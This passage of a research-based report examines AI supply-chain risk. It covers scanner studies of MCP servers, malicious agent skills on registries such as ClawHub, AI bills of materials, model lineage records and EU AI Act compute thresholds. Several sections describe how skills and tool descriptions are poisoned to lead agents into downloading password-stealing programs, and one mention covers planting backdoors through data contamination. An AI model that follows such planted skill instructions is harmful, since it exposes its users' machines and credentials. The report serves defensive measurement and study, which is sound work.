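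Only 56% of the checked findings were correct, and the rate varied greatly between types of weakness. Kraishan therefore corrected each result:

corrected share = share of servers flagged × precision

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without authentication | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
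| Passing on a user's credentials | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Letting input run as a command | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |

The scanner did well on problems that can be identified from a single line of code, such as a dependency with no version number, but badly on those where an analyst has to trace how the program uses a value, which is the purpose of reachability analysis. After correction, about 7.6% of servers had a serious weakness. This figure is rough because one person did all the checking and the scanner read at most 40 files per repository.

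The scanner found no tool poisoning, and Kraishan estimates that at most 0.03% of servers contain an obvious case. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner looked for poisoning in tool descriptions and recovered those from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. Counting only those repositories raises the limit to about 0.09%. An earlier study by Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). The gap probably reflects different definitions and detection methods more than a real decline.

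None of the 72,606 version records in the census contains the server's tool definitions, so a tool can change completely without the registry recording it. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had a change in their description, packages or address. Kraishan classes the changes at 40.6% of servers as silent, because the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these servers had a reworded general description, which may have been harmless.

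Changes of address are more serious. The registry listed 370 servers (4.2%) that had kept their name but moved to a different host. Most of these were probably routine moves, but the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify existing users of the change. Only about a third of the version records list a remote address, so the share among remote servers may be closer to 10%.

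Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. Careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the weaknesses, so the shop could treat frequent changes as a reason to examine a server, but not as proof of a fault. A project's GitHub star count was a poor guide to its safety.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers instead of their code. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers in use on the public internet, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. OAuth, a standard way of checking who is calling, was missing from 91.8% of the tested servers, though some may have used another method. The rate may not apply to all servers, because open servers are easier to test than protected ones. Within three days, 41.6% of the confirmed servers had disappeared, so an inventory of remote tools can be out of date within a week.

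### Measurements of agent-skill registries

Published estimates of how many skills are malicious range from less than 1% to almost half. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the scanners behind some of these estimates. The ClawHub registry's own scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it examined, while a scanner from the company Socket flagged 3.8% of those it examined on Skills.sh.

Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%). A scanner based on the language model GPT-5.3 flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged, compared with 27% of all the skills it examined on Skills.sh. A flag from Cisco's scanner was therefore hardly any help in predicting whether the GPT-5.3 scanner would flag a skill.

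The researchers then took a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 scanner had flagged, and used a language model to compare each skill with the code and documentation around it. This context matters because a skill that reads passwords looks suspicious alone but may be normal in a password manager's repository. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious after the comparison.

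This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it doesn't show that 99.48% of the flagged skills were safe. The 15 cases were skills that matched a suspicious repository, so a harmful skill in any other repository would not have counted. The comparison also left out ClawHub, where much of the known malware was. Two people reviewed 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all harmless. Even if 15% of such repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would include no malicious ones about one time in twenty.

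Running the skills gives more reliable results. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious by their behaviour. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the activity. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The true number may be higher, because a malicious skill can behave normally during a test.

Many more skills are insecure without being malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, and *SkillProbe* reports that 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability. Before the analysis, the researchers dropped 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed. If registries had already removed the worst skills, the study would underestimate the original risk.

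All these rates also go out of date quickly. Crawls of a single marketplace found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later, according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which sampled 6,309 listings in the summer of 2026.

Most of the malicious skills found on ClawHub came from a few sources. The Next Web reports that Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from one campaign. In May 2026, the security company Acronis described close to 600 malicious skills from 13 accounts, two of which had uploaded 533, according to SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution*.

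The attackers published skills on ClawHub that looked useful and relied on people's trust in the site. They did not have to break into ClawHub or exploit a fault in the agents. The skills led users or their agents to download and run harmful programs, including ones that steal passwords. A scanner that examines only the skill's own files may find nothing more suspicious than a link, just as static analysis of an app misses code that the app downloads later.

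These figures are counts of malicious uploads, and none of the sources gives the number of people who installed one. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, warns that attackers republish the same skill under new names and that its count includes the copies.

Attackers can also take over existing skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names anybody could have registered. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. Abandoned model names on Hugging Face have the same weakness. ClawHub does not, because it stores the skills itself, but people still uploaded malicious skills to it.

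## Bills of materials, version locks and legal responsibility

The company that made support-7b knows which revision of base-7b it started from and which data it trained on. The online shop has to reconstruct these facts only because nobody passed them on. If each component came with a record, the shop could answer the inventory question and part of the boundary question directly. The record would need to include the supplier's name, an identifier unique to that version (such as a hash), the component's parents, the operation that produced it, and any other component it depends on to work properly. Each supplier would also have to pass on the records it received, because without them later users couldn't trace the component any further back.

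### From software records to AI records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised the software bill of materials in 2018, following a practice from manufacturing. This record gives each component's origin and dependencies and can refer to known vulnerabilities. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) describes similar records for hardware, datasets, AI models and cryptographic components.

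Two common bill-of-materials formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. SPDX 3 has one set of fields for AI models and another for datasets. The model fields include limitations, energy use and whether the training data contained sensitive personal information. CycloneDX lists a model as a component, much like a library, and can attach a model card to it. It also has a pedigree section, where a supplier can name a component's ancestors. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that few tools can fill in the SPDX fields automatically, and presents one that can.

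A shortened record for the shop's support assistant might contain these entries, all invented except the Requests version:

| Component | Field | Entry | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Version | 2.34.1 | The shop, from its lockfile |
| support-7b | Hash of the weights | 9c4e… | The shop, from the file |
| support-7b | Ancestor | base-7b, hash 3b17… | The company |
| support-7b | Training data | 40,000 support conversations | The company |
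| base-7b | Training data | Not stated | The laboratory |
| Adapter | Training data | The shop's old conversations | The shop and the contractor |
| Adapter | Required base | support-7b, hash 9c4e… | The contractor |
| Parcel server | Address and tools | Address, and the list on 30 November | The shop |
| Parcel server | Libraries and subcontractors | Not stated | The delivery firm |

The shop can verify the hashes itself. If the laboratory has published base-7b, the shop can also test whether the two models are related. It has no comparable way to check the company's entry for training data, so it has to rely on the company for that information.

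### How complete the records are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated CycloneDX records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool from the software-security organisation OWASP that collects what it can from a model's public page and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and the highest was 68.7.

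| Information | Records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description that isn't placeholder text | 0.22% |

The average score overstates how much suppliers disclosed, because every record gets 20 points for items the tool fills in automatically, such as the format's name and a serial number. But the tool probably also causes some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use and evaluation metrics, were empty in all 97,940 records. Many model cards do discuss intended use, so the tool most likely fails to extract it.

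None of the fields in the study's results records the base model, which is a more serious problem for tracing suppliers. A fine-tune with a detailed card that omits its base model could therefore score higher than one whose card correctly lists the base model but little else.

A 2025 literature review by Nocera and colleagues covers AI bills of materials. Cesarano and Monperrus object that these bills document single components without connecting them into a lineage graph. CycloneDX has a pedigree section where suppliers can name a model's parents, but they can leave it empty, which suggests that the format is only part of the problem.

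### Couplings that lockfiles omit

A bill of materials lists the parts of a product, but a developer who wants to rebuild the product also needs to know which parts fit together. Package managers can check this for libraries because manifests state which versions they accept. Cesarano and Monperrus describe three couplings in AI systems that no manifest states:

- An adapter needs the exact base model that its developer trained it on.
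- A search index needs the embedding model that produced it. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that a program can find related texts by comparing lists.
- A prompt relies on the model to answer in a particular format.

Breaking one of these couplings often produces no error message. Suppose the shop's assistant searches the help pages, and the embedding model represents the page about late parcels as (1, 0) and the page about refunds as (0, 1). The shop then switches to a new embedding model, which reverses the two positions, but keeps the old index. A question about a late parcel becomes (0, 1), so the search returns the refund page and the assistant writes a fluent answer from the wrong text.

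Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole assembly, which would record these couplings along with the versions. For the shop, it might look like this:

```
model      support-7b       hash 9c4e
adapter    shop-replies     hash 71b0   requires model 9c4e
embedder   help-embedder    hash d2f8
index      help-pages       hash 05aa   requires embedder d2f8
prompt     customer-reply   hash e613   requires model 9c4e
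server     parcels          tool list saved on 30 November
```

Before the assistant starts, a program could compare the hashes and block any adapter or index that doesn't match. The rule for the prompt is stricter than necessary, since another model might answer in the same format. To relax it, the shop would have to test the new model's answers, because a changed hash doesn't show whether the change matters. Software version numbers can help show this, since a new first number commonly means that older code may stop working, but models have no such convention.

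### Why a hosted model is hard to pin

The last line of that lockfile records what the shop saw, but it can't stop the delivery firm from changing its server. Hosted models have the same problem. To restore an old version, a customer needs a local copy or an independent registry that preserves it. Customers of a hosted model usually have neither, so they depend on the provider to keep the version available. When the provider withdraws it, they can restore their own prompts and filters but not the model they tested them with.

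OpenAI has offered dated versions of some models, so Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that no version selector exists in such cases is too broad. Dated versions protect customers from routine updates until OpenAI retires them. But customers can't check a model against the date in its name as they could check a file against a hash, so they have to trust the provider not to change the weights, their numerical precision or the software that runs them.

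Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that customers negotiate versioning contracts, in which the provider commits cryptographically to a particular state of the model. Such a contract could also require the provider to keep that version available for a minimum period. Without a contract, the shop could send the same test messages every day and compare the answers, which might reveal a change but wouldn't restore the old model.

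### Signed claims about lineage

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing, where feasible, models trained on the dataset, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

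Attestations could record such links, but Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto suit only steps with a single parent and a repeatable result. The first half of this objection is overstated, because an in-toto statement can list several inputs, as any program with many source files requires. What suppliers lack is a shared way to state each input's role, for example that one model was the teacher and another supplied the starting weights. The second half is stronger, because two honest training runs rarely produce identical weights. A step can have either problem without the other:

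| Step | Parent models | Can an auditor repeat it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | One | Usually |
| Merging | Two or more | Usually, with the parents and the formula |
| Fine-tuning | One | Rarely |
| Distillation | A teacher, and sometimes a base | Rarely |

A full record of a merge can be almost as good as a reproducible build, while a signed record of a fine-tune mainly shows who made the claim. Cesarano and Monperrus also propose recording release decisions, such as the minimum score on a safety test, because a different minimum might have led the developer to release a different candidate.

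They propose that suppliers exchange short signed statements. The company might sign a statement that the model with hash 9c4e is a fine-tune of the model with hash 3b17. The shop could then look up the laboratory's statement about 3b17 without seeing anyone's training data. If the laboratory later found a serious fault in 3b17, anyone with a collection of these statements could search them for affected models.

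The company could sign a false statement, but an auditor with both sets of weights could test whether the models are related. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates a signed record during training, including file hashes and details of the computing environment. Nobody has to fill in a form afterwards, but customers still have to trust the machine that produced the record.

Suppliers may also want to keep lineage secret because their data licences forbid disclosure, their methods are trade secrets, or naming a dataset could lead to a lawsuit. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that contracts or regulation will have to make some disclosures compulsory.

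### What the law requires

For ordinary software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to draw up a bill of materials that covers at least a product's top-level dependencies. Most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027. If the shop sold its application as a product, this minimum would include Requests but not urllib3, although the urllib3 flaw could affect the application. Manufacturers do not have to publish the list. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) cites a draft of minimum contents for bills of materials that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in 2025.

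The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to supply documentation rather than a bill of materials. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must tell developers who build on a model about its intended tasks and technical design, what is needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. They must also prepare more detailed documentation for the authorities. On a form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, providers are asked to name any general-purpose models from which they made their own.

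Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), but those whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

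### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model to become its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the condition that the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, they use training compute, the number of calculations that training takes:

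C_modification > ⅓ × C_original

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. If the laboratory trained the seven billion weights of base-7b on 10 trillion tokens, it used about 4.2 × 10²³ calculations, which is above the 10²³ threshold that indicates a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens would take the company only a hundred-thousandth as much compute. To reach the one-third threshold, the company would need to fine-tune it on about 3.3 trillion tokens.

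The laboratory would therefore be the only provider of a general-purpose model in the shop's supply chain. If it released base-7b under a free and open-source licence, neither supplier would owe the shop documentation under these rules. The shop might get little more than the public summary of the laboratory's training data, and no information about the data the company used.

A modifier who can neither find out nor estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Modifiers who exceed it have to document only their own changes and data, but if the original model has systemic risk, they also take on the duties for such models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret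 the Act authoritatively.

### Applying the rule to Composer 2

If Robinson is right that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base, Cursor is far over the one-third line. If the base took B calculations, the total is about 4B and Cursor's own training took about 3B, nine times the limit of ⅓B. The rule is easy to misread because it compares the compute used for the modification with the original model's compute rather than with the total. A modifier crosses the line once its own training exceeds a quarter of the total, but the quarter Robinson cited was the base's share.

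Cursor says the newer Composer 2.5 uses the same version of Kimi K2.5. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, about 5.7 times the base model's share.

Robinson's figure came from a social media post, and Cursor may have counted compute differently from the guidelines, which exclude, for example, evaluations and failed experiments. But the result would change only if Cursor had overstated its own training compute ninefold.

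Crossing the threshold makes Cursor a provider under the EU AI Act only if Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. The European Commission treats code as text, but it doesn't count a model as general-purpose if the model can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as playing chess. Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised in software engineering, which is much broader than chess, so this exclusion may not apply.

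According to the Moonshot statement that Willison reproduced, Cursor used Fireworks AI's platform for training, which makes it slightly harder to determine who modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may help settle this. However, a company can also be the provider of a model that others developed for it, if it markets the model under its own name.

Total compute also matters, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ calculations. When a model starts from another model's weights, the guidelines include the base model's compute in the total. Assuming Composer 2's total is four times that of its base, Kimi K2.5, it would cross this second threshold if training the base took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for each token. If the formula counts only those weights, 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations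 correspond to about 13 trillion training tokens. Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, the model on which it built K2.5, so by this rough estimate Composer 2 may be over the second threshold too. A provider can still argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

### Why compute does not identify the source of a behaviour

In the post that Dataconomy reproduced, Robinson said Composer 2's evaluation results were very different because of the compute share. Cursor's long training probably explains much of the difference, but compute measures how many calculations a supplier ran, not how they changed the model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research in which contaminating 0.01% of a training set was enough to plant a backdoor. Conversely, Cursor's larger share of the compute doesn't show that Composer 2 has lost any particular behaviour of Kimi K2.5.

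The compute rules can also leave out a supplier's influence entirely. When assessing systemic risk, a developer who merges models has to count the compute used to train the parent models, but one who distils a model only has to count the compute used to generate any training text that isn't public, not the compute used to train the teacher. The calculation may therefore omit the training of a teacher from which the student learned most of its behaviour.

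The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. Its guidelines don't cover liability, so the one-third rule would not determine who should pay if a mistake by Composer 2 damaged a customer's software. An investigator could trace the mistake by running the same task on Kimi K2.5 and on any intermediate copies Cursor had kept, to see at which stage the mistake first appeared.
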